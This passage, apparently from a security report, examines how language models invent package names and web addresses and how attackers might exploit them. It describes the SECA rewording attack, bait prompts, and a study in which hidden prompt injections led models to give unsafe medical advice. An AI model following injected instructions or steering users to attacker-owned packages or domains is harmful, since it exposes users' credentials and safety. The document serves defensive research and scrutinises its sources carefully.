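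They treat the search as constrained optimization, which means making one quantity as large as possible without breaking certain rules. Call the original question *q*, the rewording *x* and a chosen wrong answer *w*. The problem is then:

maximize log *P*(*w* | *x*), subject to *E*(*x*, *q*) = 1 and *x* ∈ *N*

*P*(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the target model gives the wrong answer when given the rewording. Taking the logarithm makes tiny probabilities easier to handle without changing which rewording is best. *E* equals 1 if a second model, the checker, judges that the rewording means the same as the original question. To meet this test, each question must imply the other, the rewording must neither add nor omit anything important, and the right answer must stay the same. *N* is the set of prompts written by a third model, the proposer. Liang and colleagues assume that these prompts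 read naturally because the proposer was trained on human writing.

The search repeats four steps:

1. The proposer writes several rewordings of the best prompts so far.
2. The program asks the target model how probable the wrong answer is after each one, and keeps those that beat the current best.
3. The checker discards any that changed the meaning.
4. The most effective survivors become the starting points for the next round.

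It stops when the wrong answer is probable enough or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The attacker needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its answers, which some commercial services provide, but doesn't need access to the model's inner workings.

Liang and colleagues tested SECA on GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-4.1-Nano and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 347 multiple-choice questions in 16 subjects, and every model favoured the right answer to each question in its original wording. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and justified it with a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries. They compared SECA with the unchanged questions and with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older method that uses the model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters added to the prompt.

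| Target model | Original question | GCG | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 6.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 9.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 0.6% | 36.9% |

The unchanged questions count as successes so often because one bad answer in 30 is enough, so none of these figures is the chance of a bad answer on a single try. GCG did worse than no attack because its nonsense text made the chosen wrong answer much less likely at the start, and its search never raised the likelihood back to its original level. On the commercial and stronger open models, SECA raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. Law was among the exceptions, which is further evidence against the idea that sensitive subjects are easier to exploit.

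Some of the successes may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions. Of the pairs it had accepted as equivalent, one reviewer disagreed with 23% and the other with 32%. SECA's rewordings also tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals. But length isn't a reliable trigger. Longer mental-health prompts carried more risk, while Omar and colleagues found slightly more hallucination in their short cases.

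SECA supports the mapping use because the attacker questions the target directly. It did not test for invented names, and its method required choosing a wrong answer from a list in advance. Even so, it suggests that a red team (people who attack a system to test it) can miss a failure by trying only one wording.

### Answers that contradict a supplied text

Developers often try to reduce hallucination by giving a model relevant documents along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio adapted SECA and four other methods to this setting. The attacker could reword the user's question but not change the documents. An attack succeeded if the reworded question kept its meaning but the answer, previously faithful to the documents,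 became unfaithful.

The SECA paper tested five open and five closed models on three datasets. The version of SECA that sees only a model's answers made 10% to 51% of the closed models' faithful answers unfaithful on two of the datasets, and 47% to 70% on the third. The 70% was for GPT-5-mini, whose share of faithful answers on that dataset fell from 72% to 22%.

The third dataset's documents are deliberately false, so a model that ignores them and answers correctly from its training counts as hallucinating, although its user would learn the truth. Many of the other failures were not inventions either. In the attacks on closed models with this version of SECA, only about 11% of failures involved unsupported or fabricated content, while 23% were needless abstentions or hedges and 29% involved faulty reasoning. Abstentions were even more common on the open models, because several methods deliberately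 steered them towards the reply "Unable to answer". Sharma and colleagues also limited the study to smaller models that don't reason at length before answering.

The work therefore shows that a model's answers can still change when a question is reworded, even if the model has been given documents to draw on. It is weak evidence that an attacker could exploit this in someone else's session, because an outsider who can plant a document usually can't reword the victim's question.

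### Bait prompts for package names

One study has linked the wording of prompts to the invented package names that slopsquatters could register. In *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026), Raj and Sahu wrote 300 one-line Python requests for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. About 140 were ordinary coding tasks, 55 called for obscure libraries and 105 were adversarial. Some adversarial requests named packages that don't exist, and others were worded to elicit an invented name, for example by asking for the newest and most capable library for a task.

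A detector checked every package in the model's code. If it flagged one, the model got a second try at a more random setting, and Raj and Sahu counted a failure if that didn't help either. They divided the prompts into 18 groups of 5 to 30. Failure rates ran from 0–10% on routine tasks to 40–73% on the bait prompts. Adding up the groups gives the following totals:

| Failure rate of the groups | Number of groups | Prompts | Failures |
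|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 80 | 3 (4%) |
| 15–30% | 7 | 125 | 29 (23%) |
| 40–73% | 6 | 95 | 54 (57%) |

These rates don't measure hallucination alone, because about half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI. The detector flagged those names because details such as a missing link to a code repository looked suspicious. Raj and Sahu did not check whether each one was a squatted name or a small, legitimate project. Some groups were also tiny, and in a group of five, one prompt changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

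Asking for a fake package by name was less effective than some other prompts. The model used only one of ten such names as given. In three cases it used a similar name that the detector also flagged, and in the other six it offered real packages. In the worst group of prompts, the model failed on 22 of 30.

The study supports mapping, because the researchers typed the prompts themselves, as an attacker could. The results could carry over to related models. When Raj and Sahu passed 85 of the failed prompts to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it failed on 71 of them, often with the same names. But a name is of little use to an attacker if only baited prompts produce it. Requests for the newest library are probably the greater risk, since developers make them on their own.

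### Triggers that reach a victim

Published evidence on planted triggers comes mostly from medicine. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. Hidden instructions led the models to give unsafe treatment advice in 102 of 108 attempts, including some that supported the advice with counterfeit studies and guidelines. The attacker supplied the falsehoods, and the models only repeated or acted on them. None of these experiments tested whether a trigger planted in a victim's session could make the model invent a package or address that the attacker had already registered.

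## Invented software packages

Slopsquatting doesn't require a planted trigger, because ordinary programming questions already lead models to invent package names. Two large studies, from 2024 and 2026, measured how often this happens. There is much less evidence that attackers exploit the invented names, and some widely reported attacks used names that looked as if a model had invented them but were not model inventions.

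### From the question to running code

Mackenzie Jackson, who works for the security company Aikido, asked an AI system how to connect a Node.js program (JavaScript that runs outside a browser) to an OrientDB database. The combination is possible but uncommon, and there is no obvious package for it. According to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, the model invented some package names.

A model may put an invented package name in an install command or in an import statement, which loads a package already on the computer. If the package is missing, the import fails, and the developer is likely to try installing a package with that name.

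If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and no harm results. If an attacker has registered it, the installer downloads the attacker's files. In the simplest attacks, these include a script that runs during installation. Durnas describes scripts that send the attacker any passwords and access keys they find on the computer.

A safeguard can interrupt the attack at each step, but each has a weakness:

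| Step | What could stop it | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a name | Looking the package up before answering | Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup finds it |
| The attacker registers the name | Registry rules that reserve some names and reject near-misspellings | Many invented names resemble no real package |
| The developer or agent runs the install command | A confirmation prompt, or a check of who published the package and when | People and agents tend to approve |
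| The installer downloads the package | A malware scanner | The package can fetch its harmful part from another server |
| The package runs its code | Blocking install scripts | The code can run when a program imports the package |

A confirmation prompt helps only if someone pays attention to it. npx, npm's tool for running a package directly, displays the name of a package that isn't installed and asks whether to install it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) predicts that most people and agents will agree. Durnas recommends checking the publisher and registration date rather than the number of downloads, since malicious packages also get regular downloads.

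Attackers can already get around blocked install scripts. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that npm no longer runs these scripts by default. But OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes packages that had no install script. Each came with instructions to import it, and importing it was enough to start the malware.

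### The 2024 baseline

The first large measurement came from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They took half of their questions from Stack Overflow and used a language model to write the other half from the official descriptions of popular packages. They ran the Python questions on 16 models and the JavaScript questions on 14 of those, producing 576,000 code samples.

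Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, as a developer might after getting an error. Separately, they asked which packages the original task required. They looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. If somebody had already squatted an invented name, it counted as real, so the results are minimum rates.

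The models generated 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. These invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. The average share of references that were invented was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

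The commercial models all came from OpenAI, while most of the open ones were small enough to run on a single powerful computer. The comparison therefore reflects model size as well as whether a model is commercial or open.

To measure persistence, the researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. (Their 2025 article gives the first figure as about 45%.) An attacker therefore cannot rely on a name seen only once, but can find the stable names by repeating the prompt a few times.

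Reducing the randomness of a model's output lowered the hallucination rate somewhat. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between the lowest randomness setting and a typical one, then sharply above that. At the maximum setting, 31.8% of the packages that GPT-3.5 named were invented. But restricting the models to their more likely tokens did not reduce the rate, which fits the finding that many invented names are a model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling.

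Spracklen and colleagues also found that deleted packages and typing slips explained few of the invented names. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names had belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two edits of a real package, and almost half were at least six edits away. Confusion between languages accounted for some, since 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. An attacker could register those names on PyPI, where they would look familiar to anyone who also writes JavaScript.

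Of the distinct invented package names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. An attacker who registered one of these names at random would therefore probably reach the users of at most one model.

### Rates in 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov checked every suspect name against the live registries. The figures below come from version 4 of the paper, which replaced all earlier counts after that check.

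| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and responses without code can't include invented packages.

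Churilov concludes that these models are about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between commercial and open models has closed. The first conclusion is only approximate because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages, while Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the responses. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their hallucination rates.

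The second conclusion rests on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. Churilov accepts that smaller models may still have rates like those found in 2024. In Raj and Sahu's test of two smaller Llama models, the detector flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%). But a third of their prompts were designed to cause trouble, and some of the flags were probably wrong.

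Some false alarms probably arise because programmers import certain packages under a different name, as when they import the image library Pillow as "PIL". The name "pil" is registered separately on PyPI, and it accounted for 36 of the 90 flags that Raj and Sahu's detector raised on registered packages. Their program took names from import statements as well as install commands, so many of those 36 flags may have come from correct code. If so, fewer of the flagged names were squats or lookalikes than the paper suggests.

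The same problem may explain part of the latest difference between Python and JavaScript. In Churilov's study, every model invented packages more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones. Python's rate remained higher after he excluded correct import names, but he used a list of only about 1,157 common ones, so rarer import names still count as inventions.

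The source of the questions also affected the rate. Across all five models, 2.3% of package mentions were invented in answers to older Stack Overflow questions and 3.1% in answers to recent ones. For questions that a language model had written from package descriptions, the rates were 4.8% and 5.4%. The lower figures are probably closer to what a developer with a common problem would see, but an attacker can choose the questions that produce the most invented packages.

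### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names are the most useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach the users of four AI companies. The overlap could come from shared training text or shared naming conventions.

The 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov found, but they account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker can therefore cover much of what these models invent with a fairly short list. Most of the distinct names are rare and come from only one model each, but a few common ones recur across models.

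Outsiders cannot register some of the 104 names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to the developers of Ember, a JavaScript framework, and npm lets only the owner publish under it. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register the other 12 npm names. Churilov gives no new estimate for PyPI because the registry's security team had reviewed an earlier, longer list. News pages still repeat figures from earlier versions of the paper, 127 shared names and 53 that an outsider could register. Version 4 replaces the first figure and no longer gives a total for the second.

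Just over half of the shared names, 54, are one edit away from a real package's name, so registry rules against near-misspellings may work better on these than on invented names in general. But closeness is weak evidence that a model misspelled a real name. npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so an invented name may be close to a real one by chance.

### An accidental test of whether attackers register the names

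On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, he accidentally published it in a public GitHub repository, where it remained until 7 November. Twenty people or programs downloaded a copy from an open research archive. Earlier versions of the paper also included 13 of the names.

The mistake allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. He planned the comparison before looking at the registries. The published group was the 104 shared names, and the main comparison group was 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented and that he had never published. He matched names by length and by how often the models used them, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

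By 7 November, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. The numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything.

The result is similar across all the names. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. People registered half of those 24 within 89 days of the list leaking.

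Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the study was so small that it could reliably detect only a very large one. If 1% of names normally get registered, publication would have had to raise the share to about 10.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even with no registrations among 87 published names, the true rate for such names could plausibly be as high as about 3%, so publication could have doubled or tripled the 1% rate undetected.

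The leak was also obscure, so attackers may never have seen the list, and the result can't show what would happen if a popular website published it. Attackers can also make their own list. Churilov estimates that all the model responses cost about $1,160, and an attacker who wanted only a few names could ask far fewer questions.

The 1.1% is not a rate of attacks. The one published name that somebody registered leads to an empty package. Of the other 24, one had carried malware, which npm removed, and one was an empty package whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using them, and ordinary developers may have chosen others as plausible names for new projects.

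Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, under which somebody had previously published malware that the registries later removed. In the npm cases, a harmless placeholder now occupies the name. This is evidence that attackers and models sometimes arrive at the same names, but it doesn't show that the attackers got them from models. They may have been imitating real packages in the usual way. The finding also shows that a model can still recommend a malicious package's name after the registry has removed the package.

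### The origin of the names in reported cases

Calling a case slopsquatting requires evidence that a model invented the package name and that somebody then registered it for that reason. The best-known cases differ a lot in how well they meet this standard.

In his 2024 test, Lanyado registered the name huggingface-cli. A real tool has this name, but developers install it as part of a package called huggingface_hub, so the obvious install command is wrong. *1st April 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports that Lanyado found the name by asking several models 2,500 questions covering five programming platforms and noting which invented package names recurred.

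The Alibaba project that recommended the package was GraphTranslator, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that Alibaba has since corrected its instructions. Although this was only a researcher's test, it shows that an invented name can enter real software and attract downloads.

The invented package name react-codeshift spread without anybody planting it. It combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which help programmers update old code. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, traced it to a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written and somebody had added to a public repository in October 2025. People copied the repository, and about 100 of the copies kept the file containing the name in its original place. One user put it into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese.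 By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name, and none of these people seem to have noticed that the package didn't exist.

Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January and published an empty package. Automated scanners download most new packages on the first day, and an unused package normally gets no downloads after that. This one got one to four downloads a day over the next five days. Eriksen attributes them to AI agents following the copied instructions. That is plausible, but the counts don't show whether agents or people ran the command.

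The evidence that a model invented the name is good but indirect. Eriksen found the name in text written by a model, but didn't report asking a model to produce it again. Because people had copied the name, it could spread without a model generating it again. An attacker could exploit such names without questioning a model. Eriksen found this one by searching public code and documentation for commands that named missing packages.

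In the largest supposed case, someone published hundreds of malicious npm packages within about 48 hours in early August 2026. The packages installed malware on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. OpenSourceMalware, which first reported the campaign as slopsquatting, counted 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789, and Sonatype counted 846 components in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026).

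The original report's headline called this slopsquatting, but its text said only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". OpenSourceMalware published no model output containing any of the names. The Hacker News (2026) kept the cautious wording, while Loupia's French headline stated as fact that the packages exploited AI hallucinations. Sonatype described the names as combinations of recurring terms with other words and didn't attribute them to AI.

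The security company CloudSEK (2026) later found a better explanation when it matched 850 of the campaign's 993 npm packages to internal package names at T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. Some of the names contained the paths of internal services and were too specific to guess. Nobody has established how the attacker obtained them, though T-Bank's public code would have revealed some of its naming conventions. CloudSEK had expanded the npm count to 993 by searching its own archive, and it traced the campaign back to July, when the attacker was publishing on PyPI before moving to npm.

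The malware provided stronger evidence. Before contacting the attacker's servers, it checked whether the bank's internal software repository responded, and continued only if it did. OpenSourceMalware had seen the bank's addresses in the malware but could not tell what they were for. OSV's *MAL-2026-12276* (2026), a public malware record for one of the packages, also describes that package's name as consistent with dependency confusion.

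The campaign was therefore almost certainly an attempt at dependency confusion against one company. CloudSEK found no evidence that it succeeded. A company can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its tools never to look for private names in the public registry, but that setting does not protect against slopsquatting.

Other cases are harder to classify. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, whose name resembles that of a real code-checking tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A developer who asked a model for the tool might well get the shorter name. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. But Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name, and that the downloads may also come from outdated instructions or other software that depends on the package.

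The same doubt applies to PhantomRaven, 126 malicious npm packages that the security company Koi Security discovered in 2025. Daily Security Review's *PhantomRaven Campaign Exploits AI Package Suggestions to Get into Developer Systems* reports more than 86,000 downloads and calls the campaign slopsquatting. Many of the packages imitated tools from GitLab and Apache, and an attacker could have thought of such names without a model.

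Of the malicious packages, the one Churilov found comes closest to a confirmed case of an attacker exploiting an invented name. Models were inventing its name in April 2026, before the package existed, and someone later used the name for malware. The attacker may still have come up with the name independently, since it was a plausible one.

### Whether low rates are enough

There is a fairly strong case that the threat is overstated. None of these reports identifies a victim who installed a malicious package because a model had invented its name. About 99% of the names in Churilov's study were still unregistered after six months. The largest campaign described as this kind of attack turned out to be something else. Raj and Sahu's small model rarely failed on routine tasks. Churilov did not test agents that look up packages before recommending them.

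An attacker can register a name for free and does not need a high success rate. Churilov's 104 shared names appeared about 26 times each on average in 199,840 responses. An attacker who registered one of them could expect to reach roughly one response in 7,700, or about 130 per million similar questions. The real number could be much lower, because the study asked each question once per model, whereas developers ask routine questions far more often than obscure ones.

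Not every mention leads to an installation, but one installation may be enough. CloudSEK points out that the computers on which companies assemble their software tend to hold an unusually large number of passwords and access keys. Stealing those from a single company could make the whole effort profitable despite the low rates. Because of those rates, though, an attacker has to wait for an unknown victim, while dependency confusion offers a way to choose one. That may be part of the reason attackers seem to use invented names so rarely.

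Attackers may exploit invented package names more often than anyone has noticed. Registries count downloads but don't record why somebody wanted the package. After an attack, investigators would need the developer's conversation with the model, or the agent's logs, to tell whether the name came from the model, a typing error or an outdated tutorial.

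## Invented web addresses

Models invent web addresses as well as package names, and the addresses can mislead people who never write code. Somebody who asks a chatbot where to log in to their bank may get the address of a site the bank doesn't own. Researchers have found many invented addresses that anyone could register. There is much less evidence that attackers use models to choose which addresses to register, and the best-known case is inconclusive.

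### How a model composes an address

In the address login.example.com/account, "example.com" is the domain, which somebody has to register. The domain's owner controls the subdomains in front of it (here "login") and the paths after it (here "/account"). An attacker normally cannot claim a path or subdomain that a model invents under a bank's real domain, so the attack needs an invented domain.

Organizations build their web addresses in different ways. One bank puts its login page on a subdomain, another puts it under a path on its main domain, and a third registers a separate domain made of its name and a word such as "business". A model that hasn't memorized the address a user wants can make one up by combining the organization's name with a word from the question and a common ending such as ".com". It might add "app" for a download link, or "api" and a version number for an API endpoint,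 which is an address that programs send requests to.

A model may also copy a mistake from its training text. Bonderud's *Spooky action* describes research from 2024 on web links to ".com" domains that nobody had ever registered. People had written these links by misspelling an address or leaving a placeholder in a page.

An invented web address can do harm even if nobody opens it in a browser. Unit 42 gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant how to send notifications from an automated build system. If the assistant invents the address that receives them and an attacker owns the domain, the system could send the attacker its passwords and access keys.

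### Why reputation filters miss a new domain

Many security filters judge a domain by its history, such as earlier reports of malicious activity. A newly registered domain has no history, so it isn't on any blocklist. Attackers can keep it off blocklists for longer by showing harmless pages to security companies' automated scanners, or by making visitors solve a CAPTCHA first.

Any newly registered phishing domain has a clean record, although Unit 42 presents this as an advantage over older kinds of phishing. The larger difference is that an attacker who relies on a chatbot's answer to bring victims to the site doesn't have to send an email that a filter could inspect.

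### Unit 42's search for invented domains

Unit 42 wrote its 685,339 prompts with an automated system that first researched the products and portals of the 913 brands. The prompts used known triggers of hallucination, such as false premises and appeals to authority. The researchers ran them on two models from different families, released in April and June 2025. They tested each model at temperatures of 0.1 (very predictable output), 0.7 and 1.5 (very random output).

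The models produced 2.1 million distinct URLs (full web addresses), of which 809,455, or 37%, led nowhere. Most of these were on domains that somebody already owned:

| Invented part | Share of the URLs that led nowhere | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 49.7% | The domain's owner |
| Subdomain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| Domain | 10.8% | Anyone |

Unit 42 puts the number of unregistered domains at about 250,000, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. The last row amounts to about 87,630 URLs, which can't contain more than that many domains because each URL has only one. Even the smaller number would give attackers many domains to register.

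The 37% is a share of distinct URLs, each counted once however often a model gave it. The researchers left out responses in which a model abstained or gave no URL. The figure is therefore not the chance that a user gets a dead link.

One model produced a smaller share of dead URLs than the other (27.5% compared with 44.6%), but it invented the domain itself much more often, which left attackers more domains to exploit. Based on Unit 42's percentages, it produced roughly 54,000 URLs on unregistered domains, compared with roughly 34,000 for the other model.

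Dead URLs were still common at lower temperatures, which make a model's output more predictable. Their share was 34.6% at the lowest temperature, 32.5% at the middle one and 43.1% at the highest.

Unit 42 identified the domains most valuable to an attacker by checking whether a model kept giving them at different temperatures and whether different models gave the same ones. A domain that a model still gives at a temperature of 0.1 is among its most likely answers, so ordinary users are more likely to receive it.

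Different models may rarely invent the same domain. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found an average overlap of only 0.70% between the domains that four models invented. If agreement between models is rare, it could be a more useful signal, because it would narrow a very long list of domains to a short one. But Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains showed either signal, or whether attackers registered those domains more often than the rest.

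Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against malicious domains, and its article promotes those products. The company therefore benefits if the threat looks large. The two models were also small, inexpensive versions built for high volume, and stronger models were available at the time.

### Addresses that were already malicious

Threat intelligence systems flagged 13,229 of the URLs (0.61%) as malicious. About two thirds were associated with malware and 16.2% with phishing. Another 13.7% involved unwanted software such as adware, and 3.0% belonged to servers that attackers use to control infected computers.

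These URLs were already malicious when Unit 42 analysed them, so they aren't evidence that attackers registered domains because models had invented them. A model may instead have learned a scam address from its training text.

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) gave language models the text of 28,570 known scam pages and had them write programming requests on the same subjects. They then gave the requests to four models, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious URL. Ordinary programming questions would probably produce fewer, since all of these requests were based on scams.

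In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 after asking for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading site that had no official API. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam web address, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes. According to Chen and colleagues, attackers had spread documentation for the address on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites, so the model had not invented it.

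Unit 42 gives the order of events for only six domains:

| Target | When somebody registered the domain | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the models invented it | Fake shop (Montana Empire) |
| National postal service | 51 days after | Malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days after | Copy of the site that stole logins |
| Another betting company | 40 days after | Site built on the same template |
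| European regional bank | 35 days after | A repeat registration |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Site that stole staff logins |

The first four cases are the strongest evidence, but they involve at most three attackers, because one attacker registered both betting domains within 18 minutes of each other. Someone had owned the European bank's domain before, and the attack on the Emirati bank began long before Unit 42's models produced the name.

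Unit 42 argues that the models can't have learned the malicious domains in training because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. But an attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025, two months before one of the models came out. Unit 42 gives no registration dates for the domains behind the 13,229 URLs.

### Did the Montana Empire attacker use a model's invention?

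On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system collected 13 invented URLs on a domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. Both models produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. Unit 42 put the domain on a watchlist and monitored new registrations, which can give defenders an early warning.

Somebody registered the domain on 31 March and set up a fake shop, which Unit 42 detected the same day. The shop collected payment details and national identity data. Its operator could also intercept the one-time passwords that banks send to confirm a payment. Unit 42 named the software behind the shop Montana Empire, after a phrase in its control panel. Gurucul's *Montana Empire* (2026) describes the target as Turkish and says the software imitated four different shops.

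The attacker had left a copy of the software on the server, including a project folder from an AI coding assistant. Logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy real shops and write the site's code. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain the same way Unit 42's own system did, through a model's prediction. But the logs it describes are about building the site, and it reports nothing in them about how the attacker chose the domain.

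The attacker could easily have thought of the name without a model. Criminals were adding words to brand names long before chatbots were common, and Unit 42's *Cybersquatting* gives the example of "payments" added to Netflix's name. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) points out that companies also register similar names themselves, for new products or to keep them from attackers. Unit 42 treats the Emirati case as proof that models' inventions are predictable. The case also suggests that attackers can think of the same names on their own, although this attacker might have asked an older model.

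The 23-day gap is weak evidence too. Unit 42 was watching a very large number of plausible names, and people would have registered some of them anyway. To judge whether the models made a difference, we would need to know how many names people registered from the watchlist, and how many they registered from a similar set of names that no model had invented. Unit 42 gives neither figure. Its prediction was correct, but the case doesn't show where the attacker got the name.

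Whether a domain name came first from the model or the attacker matters less for users' safety. Once an attacker owns a domain that a model tends to recommend, the model can send people there either way. However, Unit 42 doesn't identify any victim who reached one of these sites through a model.

### Ordinary login questions

Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke inventions, whereas Netcraft asked the kind of question that a customer might. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published in July 2025, researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. One prompt said that the user had lost a bookmark and needed the website. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (domains with any subdomains) on 97 domains:

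- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand;
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without active content;
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's test doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site, because it counted each domain once, however many answers gave it. If a model gives a bank's real domain nine times and an invented one once, half of the domains are wrong but only a tenth of the answers are. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) also mistakenly applied the 34% to the 131 hostnames rather than to the domains.

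An attacker could not have registered all 28 inactive domains either, because the parked ones already had owners. Netcraft also reports, without giving figures, that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, as one would expect if models know less about them. Like Palo Alto Networks, Netcraft sells protection against the threat it describes.

### Domains and accounts in generated code

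Li and Gao of the University of Delaware looked for invented addresses in code. They collected programming questions from Stack Overflow, adapted them to five programming languages and asked each in four ways. Together with a separate set of questions about automated builds, these made 439,138 prompts. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small models based on Llama 3.1, all of which were old when the paper appeared in September 2025.

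An outsider could have taken over between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains in the models' answers. Some were real domains that had expired, including the former website of a JavaScript package still downloaded 433 times a week. An expired domain can be more useful to an attacker than an invented one, because old links and software may still point to it.

Invented GitHub accounts were more common, at 5.83% to 18.04%. They also give attackers more options, since whoever registers an account can create any number of repositories under it. One Llama model recommended six repositories under a single account that didn't exist. Agents that clone such repositories without checking the owner are exposed to the attack that Spira and colleagues describe.

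The models did worst when Li and Gao asked for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. These files identify plugins by account and repository, and the service downloads and runs each plugin during the build. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins the models named could not be found. Most were under accounts that an outsider couldn't register, but 15% to 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins were available. One of the Llama models placed 26 plugins under the same nonexistent account.

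### Newer models and web search

Newer models still invent domains when pressed for a long list. Mashood and Nabeel asked four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands. When the models answered from memory, an average of 54% to 82% of the domains belonged to the brand, depending on the model. Some of the others may have been real domains that belonged to somebody else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on some well-known brands but fabricated domains for brands that own few. Because the models had little room to abstain when asked for exactly 50 domains, these rates are a poor guide to how they answer ordinary questions.

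Web search can help, but only if it works. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's search tool timed out for most brands. The model then made up plausible domains, and only 4.7% of its answers were right on average.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the links that ten search-equipped systems gave in answers to research questions. Between 3% and 13% of the URLs didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Most of these probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

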